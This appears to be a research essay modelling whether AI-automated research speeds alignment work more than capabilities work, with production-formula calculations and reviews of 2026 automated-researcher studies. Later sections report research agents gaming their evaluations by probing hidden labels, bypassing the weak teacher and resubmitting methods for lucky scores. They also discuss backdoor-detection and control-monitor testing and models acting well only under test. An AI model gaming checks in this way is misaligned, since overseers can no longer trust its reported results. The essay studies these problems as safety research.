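The requirement can fall below current spending only through savings that companies haven't yet made. Some are available now. Kyutai could have skipped its ablations for the paper and, with perfect foresight, its failed runs, but together these used about 21 percent of its compute, far less than the nine-tenths reduction supposed in the objection. Larger savings are possible in individual studies, as Porian and colleagues showed, with hindsight, for the Chinchilla scaling rule. A company may also be running many experiments that it could cut without losing much progress, but no one could identify them from its accounts.

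Future proxies could lower the compute requirement further, especially in areas where current ones are poor. Reinforcement learning took 19 percent of Olmo 3's development compute. A proxy that cut the compute for those experiments to a tenth would reduce the development total by 17 percent for the same set of experiments. Ai2 might well use the freed compute to run more experiments. Its total compute use would then stay the same, even though its current rate of progress would require less.

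## Whether research labour can replace experiment compute

Better proxies would let a company learn as much with fewer chips, but inventing those proxies takes research labour. If automation multiplies research labour faster than compute, as the case for the safety advantage assumes, the effect on capabilities research will depend on how well labour can replace experiments. Extra researchers can choose experiments more carefully, design smaller ones and stop failing ones early, but they still need compute to test their ideas.

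### The production formula

Economists often use this formula for output that depends on two inputs:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of research, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. All three are multiples of today's level, so they start at 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

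If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can add to output. Then ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and Y approaches a ceiling of a^(1/ρ). When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = K^a L^(1−a), which has no ceiling but gives diminishing returns to labour. When σ is 0, the inputs are perfect complements, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels, and more of one is useless without more of the other.

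Tom Davidson applies this to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Sceptics of very fast progress had borrowed a σ of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With a = 0.5, the ceiling is then 0.5^(−2.5) ≈ 5.7, so even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would make progress only about six times faster. Other economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

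Davidson gives several reasons to distrust the comparison with factories. In factory studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. The studies also measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods σ tends to be higher, perhaps because firms reorganise to make better use of whichever input is plentiful. A washing-machine factory also has no equivalent of trying an idea on a small model first. Davidson thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible.

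### Two estimates from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself. It uses 27 observations, one per company per year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The method assumes that companies do their research as cheaply as they can, so the mix of inputs they buy shows how well compute and labour can replace each other. If compute became ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company with a σ of 1 would use ten times as much research compute per employee, and the split of its spending would stay the same. With a σ of 0.71 it would use only about five times as much, and with 2.58 about 380 times as much.

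Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58 when they treated raw compute as the input, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. When they instead used the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, reasoning that larger target models need larger tests, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which experiments and labour would be perfect complements.

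The two answers differ because a unit of computation became much cheaper relative to wages, while training runs grew so quickly that the price of one full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies responded to the cheaper computation by using far more of it per employee.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates in several ways:

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
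|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wage levels used to isolate price effects | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate of 0.89 is slightly below 1, which implies that compute and labour are complements. So the finding that raw compute and labour are substitutes depends on how one calculates the price of compute.

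The near-zero estimates seem more stable but are also imprecise. Whitfill and Wu simulated the errors in their data and got a standard error of 0.42 for their main estimate. This gives a 95 percent interval that extends to about 0.72, which just includes the manufacturing figure. Extra labour alone would not speed up research if σ were 0, but could speed it up almost sixfold if σ were 0.71.

Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the raw-compute model. If it were correct, adjusting for the size of training runs should have left σ about the same, but σ fell from 2.58 to roughly zero. This shows that the raw-compute model is missing something, but not that the adjusted model is right.

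### The extrapolation factor

Whitfill and Wu define the number of near-frontier experiments as

E = x · K_res/K_tra,

where K_res is research compute, K_tra is the compute used for training the company's models, and x is the extrapolation factor. If research compute equals training compute, the company can afford one full-size experiment. If it can trust experiments a thousandth of that size, it can afford a thousand, so x is 1,000.

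Even an x this large does not settle the argument in favour of labour, because a fixed x has no effect on the estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu work with logarithms, which turn multiplication by x into the addition of ln x. This adds the same amount to every observation, so it shifts the fitted line up or down without changing its slope.

A fixed x doesn't change the conditions for explosive growth either. In the model, algorithms improve at the rate

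dA/dt = θA^φ F^λ,

where A is the quality of the algorithms, F is the research effort given by the production formula and θ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new discoveries, and proportional improvements get harder to find if it is below 1. Once AI systems can replace human researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more of them, so labour grows along with A. With the number of chips fixed, growth becomes explosive if

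- φ + λ > 1, when σ is above 1;
- φ + (1 − a)λ > 1, when σ is 1;
- φ > 1, when σ is below 1.

The last condition is much harder to meet. When research labour and compute are complements, research effort has a ceiling, so growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find so quickly that human researchers would have set off an explosion by themselves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible. None of the three conditions contains x. Raising x from 100 to 1,000 and holding it there would make research faster and lift the ceiling tenfold, but would not remove it.

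If x instead grew in proportion to training compute, its growth would cancel the growth in K_tra, and E would depend only on K_res. The near-frontier model would then become the raw-compute model. So the choice between a σ of 2.58 and a σ of zero depends partly on whether extrapolation has been improving.

Compute per innovation in Barnett's catalogue grew about 2.5-fold a year, compared with 4.1-fold for notable training runs, so the truth probably lies in between. If each innovation still took the same number of informative experiments, x rose by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or elevenfold in five years. This estimate is rough because the catalogue leaves out so much.

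### Research compute as a third of training compute

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in every year, because a press report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. They call research compute their coarsest variable.

Using later spending data, Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute. If so, the company used about nine times as much compute on everything else as on final runs, rather than the assumed third as much. The assumption would be off by a factor of about 28 for OpenAI and, by the same calculation, about 10 for MiniMax and 21 for Z.ai, although neither MiniMax nor Z.ai is in the sample. The true errors are probably smaller, because some of that other compute went to synthetic data rather than experiments.

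A constant error of this kind is harmless, for the same reason that a fixed x is. A ratio that changes over time is a bigger problem, and there are signs that it has changed. Development compute was about equal to final training compute for an earlier generation of Ai2's Olmo models, but about 4.6 times as large for Olmo 3. If the leading companies' ratios also rose as compute got cheaper, the raw-compute estimate of σ is too low.

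The near-frontier estimate has a worse problem. If research compute is always a third of training compute, then K_res/K_tra, and with it the number of near-frontier experiments, never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. With the ratio fixed, only headcount can vary, so the σ of about zero means that, for a given amount of training compute, companies' headcounts hardly responded to the price of labour relative to compute. This is very indirect evidence about whether research labour can replace large experiments.

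### Fewer large experiments without slower progress

Davidson argues from the history of the field that a shortage of near-frontier experiments can't be a hard limit on progress. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments close to the size of the largest models. If progress had depended on such experiments, it should have slowed down, but it didn't.

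The decline could be large. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010 and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. Ten years at those rates would cut the number of full-size experiments the world could run by a factor of between 7 and 64. (The figure for chips is recent, so it may not hold for the whole decade.)

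Josephson replies that the companies' "small" runs have grown too. This doesn't fully answer Davidson, whose argument concerns the size of experiments relative to the largest models, because small runs can grow every year and still shrink relative to those models.

Another problem with the argument from history is that it counts experiments worldwide. A leading company whose budget grew as fast as its training runs could have kept its own number of large experiments steady. Research staff at the leading companies also grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year in recent years, and the extra labour may have partly made up for the missing experiments.

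A slowdown in research may also not show up in measured progress, because most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found increase with the size of training runs. Cunningham and colleagues summarise that work as showing progress of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Some frontier progress would therefore have continued for a while even if researchers had stopped finding anything new, because companies kept building bigger models.

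Even so, the history is hard to reconcile with a σ of zero and a fixed x, at least for the field as a whole, because discoveries would then have fallen along with the number of large experiments. Either labour made up for some of the missing large experiments or researchers learned more from small ones.

Davidson also points out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new recipe halves the compute needed for a given level of capability, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level. Whitfill and Wu reply that the gain cancels out, because the same recipe makes the target model more capable, so experiments have to be run at a higher level of capability too. They are right about a company that always trains the most capable model it can. Davidson is right about a company that holds its target's capability fixed for a while and works on reaching it with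 less compute, since better algorithms then allow more near-frontier experiments.

### Forecasts from 2026

More recent work hasn't settled the value of σ. Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive and say the form of the production formula for AI research isn't obvious. They ask the narrower question of how much research effort rises when AI gets slightly better.

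Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. They calculate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's staff reported in a 2026 survey that AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues count a gain of 16 points from early 2025, so a fourfold increase works out to about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the effect of each point is growing.

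The gain of 9 percent a point shrinks further when experiment compute is included, because people's productivity is only one part of research effort. In the σ = 1 version of the formula, if labour has a weight of 0.3, making it four times as productive multiplies research effort by only 4^0.3 ≈ 1.5, which is a gain of 2.6 percent a point.

AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding work inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months. A company with a fixed number of chips therefore has to take compute from experiments to run more AI researchers, unless the software that runs them becomes more efficient.

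Adding more AI labour of the same quality can also stop producing new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars had been spent on running them and their experiments. Human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 per 1 percent speedup. The agents' results come from a single run, and newer agents may do better.

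Epoch AI also argues that if many improvements have their full effect only in larger training runs, software progress will slow once those runs stop growing, however many experiments researchers can do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many improvements of this kind because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

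The forecasts differ less than the arguments behind them. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, at some point, software improvements alone will have the same effect within a year as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. Epoch AI's author leans towards strong compute bottlenecks but still puts the chance of similar software progress in a year at about 15 percent.

Some forecasts leave out experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a set of tasks that AI gradually takes over, with a baseline σ of 0.61 between tasks and a range from 0 to 0.83. Explosive growth occurs in 49 percent of the simulations, and learning σ exactly would remove only 2 percent of the uncertainty about whether it occurs. But the only compute in the model is what runs the AI researchers. Tadepalli states that the model doesn't cover shortages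 of experiment compute, so the 2 percent figure isn't evidence that such shortages are unimportant.

### A hundredfold increase in labour

Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 100 while the supply of chips stays the same, and let K in the production formula stand for the number of informative experiments. Better extrapolation then counts as more K. With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, research speeds up by

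[0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100^(−0.4)]^(−2.5) ≈ 3.9

if x stays fixed. If x also rises tenfold, it speeds up by

[0.5 × 10^(−0.4) + 0.5 × 100^(−0.4)]^(−2.5) ≈ 24.5.

The same calculation for other values of σ gives these speedups:

| σ | ρ | 100 times the labour | 10 times the x | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 35.4 | 4.6 | 46.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 3.2 | 31.6 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 24.5 |
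| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 10 |

If x stays fixed, the speedup ranges from none to a factor of 35, depending on σ. If x rises tenfold, the range narrows to between 10 and 46. For a company that already has the extra labour, a tenfold rise in x makes research 10 times faster if σ is 0, but only 1.3 times faster if σ is 2.58. Someone who thinks compute is a severe bottleneck should therefore care most about extrapolation.

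The starting point, where K is 1, already includes the savings from today's proxies, so they don't change these figures. Further savings depend on whether AI researchers can make small experiments more informative than they are now.

The weight a matters too, and 0.5 may be too low. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company buys its inputs in the cheapest combination, each input's share of spending equals its weight at the starting point. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent a little over twice as much on research and development compute, excluding final runs, as on all their staff, which suggests an a of about 0.7. With that a and a ρ of −0.4, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only 2.1 times as fast if x is fixed, and 16 times as fast if x rises tenfold.

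A one-off rise in x raises the ceiling on research speed once, but growing labour might keep raising it. Suppose x grows as the square root of labour, which would give the tenfold rise in the example. If labour then grew to 10,000 times today's level, x would rise 100-fold and research would be about 390 times faster (with a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4). With the same labour but x fixed, research would be 5.3 times faster. As long as x keeps rising with labour, research speed has no ceiling, even if labour and compute are strong complements.

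Nobody has measured how x responds to labour, and the evidence on proxy experiments is mixed. Theory produced the muP rules, careful tuning corrected the 2020 scaling rule, and finer metrics made some benchmarks useful for small models. This kind of work takes little compute, and AI researchers could do much more of it.

Some limits look harder to overcome with research labour, such as the noise between training runs and the minimum ability a model needs for reinforcement learning experiments. Karpathy's agents showed that AI can run many small experiments, but not that it can learn more from each one.

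A moderate rise in x therefore seems likely for language-model pretraining, where researchers already have good proxies and know many of the ways they fail. It is much less certain for reinforcement learning and untried methods. If x does rise substantially, automation will speed up capabilities research far more than would be expected from its current need for compute, and the safety advantage will shrink unless safety research gains as much.

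### Proposed experiments

Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies measure the trade-off directly, by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and comparing their progress. They admit this would be expensive. Using AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers in a survey how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

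The survey could show roughly how much labour and compute each matter today, but it would provide little evidence about σ. With a = 0.5, doubling the labour speeds research up by a factor of 1.47 if σ is 2.58, 1.41 if σ is 1, and 1.38 if σ is 0.71. No manager can judge their own team precisely enough to tell these apart. Only perfect complements would be clearly distinguishable, because doubling the labour would then not speed research up at all.

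The version with AI labour looks more useful for this reason, and it is also cheaper than hiring people. A company can't easily give one team a hundred times as many human researchers as another, but it could run a hundred times as many AI agents. The predicted speedups at that level are 35, 10 and 3.9, which are far enough apart for even a noisy experiment to distinguish. However, the agents would have to be good enough to make use of the extra effort. If they ran out of ideas as quickly as those in METR's test, their lack of ability would look like a shortage of compute.

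Epoch AI suggests repeating ablations at larger scales and studying how much progress researchers make when compute is scarce. Combining the two would come closer to measuring x. Teams with very little compute could recommend changes, which the organisers would then test in much larger runs. Repeating this with each new generation of AI researchers would show whether they were getting better at using small models to predict which changes work in large ones.

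## Whether safety research keeps an advantage

The speedups calculated so far apply only to capabilities research. For safety research to keep an advantage, it must need less compute relative to labour than capabilities research does, and that difference must remain even if automated researchers learn to get more out of small capabilities experiments.

### Compute needs by type of work

Theoretical work needs the least compute. A researcher trying to prove that a training method can't reward dishonesty may need only a few toy models. But AI companies aren't counting on theory to solve the alignment problem, and Anthropic has justified building frontier models partly by arguing that safety researchers need to study them.

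Evaluations require running a finished model, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a third of what training takes. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so a billion tokens of test conversations would take about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 1/3,000 of the compute used in SmolLM3's final training run. Testing for rare failures takes much more compute. If a model misbehaves in one task out of a million, a tester has to run about 3 million tasks for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once. At 10,000 tokens per task, those tests would take about 1 percent of SmolLM3's training compute. At a million tokens per task, which is plausible for an agent that works for hours, they would take about as much compute as the whole training run.

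Training interventions, which change a model's behaviour with further training, can take very little compute because the researcher starts from an existing model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised such interventions for small models, and each attempt was given about 30 minutes on one GPU. At that rate, training with the 1,601 methods the agents proposed would take about 800 GPU-hours, less than three of Hugging Face's standard ablations take.

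Interpretability can take far more. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked for the concepts that Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet represents internally. A model seems to represent many more concepts than its signal has numbers, so each number mixes several concepts. To separate them, the team trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds the signal x from a large dictionary of directions:

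x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the direction for feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖,

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt signal and the second keeps most features at zero. Ideally, each remaining feature then stands for something a person can recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a security flaw in computer code.

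The largest dictionary had 34 million features, but 65 percent of them never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. It had 32 times as many features as the smallest dictionary but only about 11 times as many active ones, and it covered a single layer of the model. Templeton and colleagues thought that their list of features was probably orders of magnitude short of complete, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model.

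That estimate applies to one method and a very ambitious goal. A researcher who wants to detect lying may need only a few of the features, but it is hard to know whether an important one is missing without a full list.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay by an alignment researcher, argues more broadly that safety needs compute. It argues that researchers need productive ways to turn more compute into honesty, monitoring and faithfulness to what users intend, rather than one clever idea. If so, safety research could become more compute-intensive as it matures.

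### What safety teams use

Until recently, outsiders had almost no figures on how much compute AI labs give to safety research. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how it divides its compute. Safety work took about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The sample covered a single week, 13 to 20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Anthropic calls the figure conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute.

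Six percent is still a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100 chips in December 2025. About two-thirds of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If the chips were divided the same way, safety research's 6% of that portion was about 47,000 chips. In one week they would provide 7.9 million GPU-hours, almost as many as Ai2 used for final training and development of its Olmo 3 models.

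The number of people sharing that compute is uncertain. The data firm Glass.ai counted 119 full-time safety staff at Anthropic, and 373 among more than 11,000 employees at four leading companies, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Anthropic objected that the count was much too low. If the true number were ten times as high, each person would have about 40 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, those chips would cost $700,000 a year, twice the pay of a junior research scientist. Compute would then make up two-thirds of the combined cost of compute and pay, close to the 70 percent that the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai suggest for research as a whole.

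This counts against the claim that safety research has low compute intensity, but some of those chips run AI agents that do safety research, and their work counts as labour in the production formula. If half of the chips do this, compute's share falls to a third. In Anthropic's figures, safety received about 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research, twice its share of all compute, which suggests that such use is relatively common in safety. If most of that compute runs AI researchers, safety teams devote about twice as large a fraction of their compute to labour as capabilities teams do, as we would expect if safety research has an advantage.

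As with capabilities research, these figures show the compute spent, not the compute required.

### Small models as proxies for safety

Safety researchers already use many of the same methods as capabilities researchers. Templeton and colleagues trained many small autoencoders, fitted power laws to the results, and used them to choose how long to train the 34-million-feature version. They also extrapolated the best learning rates from smaller runs. The loss fell predictably with compute, though they warn that loss is only a rough measure of whether people can understand the features.

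Researchers can also build the problem they want to study. For example, they can train a small model to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase, then check whether a detection method finds the hidden behaviour. Because they know what they put in, they can score the method exactly. In AI control, researchers test monitoring systems against models that act as saboteurs. However, a flaw added on purpose may be easier to find or remove than one that develops during ordinary training.

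Researchers also use proxy experiments to study oversight. No one can yet test how well people supervise an AI far more capable than they are, so researchers have a weak model supervise a stronger one. They can repeat the experiment with wider capability gaps between the two models and see whether supervision gets worse in a predictable way.

Some dangerous properties may not exist in small models. To behave well only when it is being tested, for example, a model must be able to tell a test from real use, which a small model may be unable to do. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made models more aware of being evaluated, but only in experiments on larger models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They also point out that some failures are too minor in weak models for anyone to have built a test, yet could become dangerous in stronger ones. In such cases a small experiment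 has nothing to measure, as with reinforcement learning on problems a model never solves.

A wrong extrapolation is also harder to notice in safety research. If a new architecture works in small models but not in the target model, the target's loss will be higher than predicted. But if a method makes a small model honest and teaches the target only to appear honest in tests, the target's test results could look excellent, so even testing the target itself can mislead researchers.

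### Anthropic's automated researchers

In 2026, Anthropic published two studies of AI agents doing alignment research on small models. These studies are among the best evidence on whether such work can be automated and whether its results carry over to larger models.

The April study, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, concerned the supervision of a strong model by a weak one. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, small enough for each training run to take less than two hours. The agents had to raise the performance gap recovered,

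PGR = (s − w)/(c − w),

where w is the teacher's score, s is the student's score after learning with the teacher's help, and c is the score the student would reach with correct labels. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the task of judging which of two chat responses is better, and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 on the same task in five days, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 spent on tokens and training.

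The gains only partly carried over to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at checking code, because it relied on the student's own initial guesses, which were poor for code.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by only 0.5 points, which could have been noise. The method needed the model to have clear preferences between pairs of responses, and on the production data those preferences were too weak. The team suspects that a better way of asking for them would help. It tried only one method, so this failure doesn't show that small-model results never transfer. The team also found that ideas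 involving reinforcement learning or learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models, but these might work on more capable ones.

The August study by Chen and colleagues had more success with transfer, though over a much shorter distance. They gave teams of five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, ten problems such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each problem, the agents improved a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, as measured by three to five benchmarks. The agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

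On all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, the improvements persisted. That is encouraging, but DeepSeek's latest flagship model has about 800 times as many parameters as the smallest models in the study.

The agents also did better than human researchers, though the comparison favored the agents. Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on a proposal. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems that people worked on. But only the agents could test and revise their ideas, and taking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores makes them look better than they are.

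Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment on a production-grade model. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten problems in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the early version's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure.

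That comparison makes the agent look better than it should. The usual procedure has to address many more problems than these ten, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The agent's score also comes from the automated audit it was trying to improve on, whereas in the small-model experiments the team kept that audit for the final test.

More importantly for proxies, the agent developed its solution directly on the large model. So the experiment shows that automated researchers can make progress at production scale, but it doesn't test whether methods found on small models work there. Only the Sonnet 4 experiment tested that directly, and it found no clear gain. The Opus experiment also shows that safety researchers can sometimes work without proxies, because a short round of further training on a large model takes far less compute than training a new one.

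### Comparing the speedups

The production formula makes it possible to compare the two fields. Suppose automation gives each of them 100 times as much labour, while the supply of chips stays the same. As before, set ρ to −0.4 and give compute a weight of 0.5 in capabilities research. Give it a weight of 0.2 in safety research. Safety then speeds up by

[0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 100^(−0.4)]^(−2.5) ≈ 16.4,

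compared with 3.9 for capabilities, so safety speeds up 4.2 times as much.

The result changes if automated researchers also learn to extrapolate better, which raises the extrapolation factor x. The table shows what happens if x rises tenfold in capabilities alone or in both fields. The last column repeats the comparison with ρ = 0.

| Change in x | Safety speedup (ρ = −0.4) | Capabilities speedup (ρ = −0.4) | Safety ÷ capabilities (ρ = −0.4) | Safety ÷ capabilities (ρ = 0) |
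|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Tenfold in capabilities only | 16.4 | 24.5 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| Tenfold in both | 51.7 | 24.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Better extrapolation in capabilities research alone can therefore reverse the advantage. The speedups become equal when x rises about 5.8-fold if ρ = −0.4, or about 16-fold if ρ = 0. If extrapolation improves equally in both fields, safety keeps about half of its original lead. Better proxies help capabilities research more because compute was limiting it more.

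It matters a great deal whether safety research can use proxies as well as capabilities research can. The August study suggests that it can for narrow problems with good benchmarks, at least between models of similar size. For problems that appear only in very capable models, the situation is more likely to resemble the middle row.

The weights are illustrative because nobody has measured them for either field. The August study gives some support for a weight of 0.2 in one kind of safety research. Running five agents for the maximum of 48 hours at $4 an hour each would cost $960. Training 150 models for half an hour each would cost $150 to $225 at $2 to $3 per GPU-hour. Training would then make up 14 to 19 percent of the combined cost. Including the compute for testing the models could raise that share.

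The estimates from Anthropic's overall safety compute are higher. With a weight of a third, safety would speed up 7.8 times, only twice as much as capabilities, and the ratio of safety's speedup to that of capabilities would fall to 0.32 if capabilities alone extrapolated better. With a weight of two-thirds, safety would speed up 2.3 times, which is less than capabilities would speed up even without better extrapolation.

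At least one other model uses a weight near 0.5 for capabilities. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With that weight and ρ = 0, safety's initial lead shrinks from 4.0 to 3.2.

These ratios compare each field with its own current pace. If safety research is already far behind, it may not catch up in time even if it speeds up twice as much as capabilities research.

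### Feedback and human judgement

The comparison also assumes that 100 times as much labour is equally useful in both fields. Many people who study automated alignment research doubt this, because researchers can improve only what they can evaluate. The forecast of which areas AI will speed up first scored safety much lower than capabilities on clarity of feedback. The two Anthropic studies avoided the issue because they used problems with a measurable score.

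Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how hard it is to evaluate. Some tasks have a numerical measure of success, such as a benchmark score. Empirical alignment research is harder to judge, but people have a good record of judging ordinary science. Conceptual research is the hardest, because often people can check an argument only by thinking about it. Much theoretical safety work is conceptual, so the work that needs the least compute may also be the hardest to automate.

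Automated safety research could mislead developers as well as progress slowly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a case in which the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything, but its work contains systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developers then wrongly believe that their next model is safe. A hundred times as much research of this kind could make them more confident without making the model any safer.

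Even on measurable problems, the agents looked for ways around the test. In the April study, one agent found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. Others worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. In the August study, monitors caught cheating in 2.4 percent of attempts. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues also found that improvements didn't generalise when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, so people have to build several good benchmarks for each problem.

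Human judgement can be added to the production formula as a third input that doesn't grow. Suppose it has a weight of 0.3 in safety research, leaving 0.5 for labour and 0.2 for compute. With ρ = −0.4, a hundredfold increase in labour then speeds up safety by

[0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 100^(−0.4)]^(−2.5) ≈ 3.9,

exactly the same as capabilities. The whole advantage from needing less compute has gone. If x also rises tenfold in both fields, safety speeds up 7.0 times and capabilities 24.5 times, because better experiments do nothing for the shortage of judgement.

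*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, the position paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that useful automated research depends mainly on institutional capacity, which companies and governments have to build. In the formula, this capacity is another input that doesn't grow with the number of AI researchers. The paper criticises the assumption that AI ability is what limits alignment research, and that safety progress will therefore keep up with the risks as models improve. Some forecasters have concluded from this assumption that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

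Anthropic's results count against the strongest version of this view. On problems that people already knew how to measure, agents made quick progress with little human guidance, and starting them from experienced researchers' ideas didn't improve their results. But people had first chosen the problems, validated the benchmarks, hidden the test data and set up monitors to catch cheating. This preparation is a small-scale example of the capacity that the paper says is missing, and it would be much harder for problems that nobody knows how to measure.

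Wen, Qiu and colleagues also expect, based on their own experiment, that the main bottleneck in alignment research will shift from finding and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities as the remaining failures become harder to observe, especially those that appear only after an agent has worked for days. Each test would then take many long runs, so safety research would also need more compute.

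AI may be able to relieve the shortage of judgement. Carlsmith suggests using automated researchers first for empirical work on better ways to check AI outputs, and then using those methods to check conceptual work. Anthropic hopes progress on weak supervision will let people train agents to judge research that has no simple score. If this works, the weight of 0.3 for human judgement would shrink over time.

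Capabilities research needs judgement too. Companies must decide which abilities matter and whether a higher score reflects real progress, and long tasks give slow feedback in both fields. If human judgement has a weight of 0.1 in capabilities research, taken from labour's share, capabilities speed up only 2.8 times instead of 3.9, and safety regains its lead, at a ratio of 1.4. Carlsmith adds that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve evaluation problems that hold back capabilities, and that safety researchers could use some of the solutions. But the solutions would have to arrive early enough, and methods adequate for judging a commercial product may not be adequate for judging whether a very capable AI is safe.
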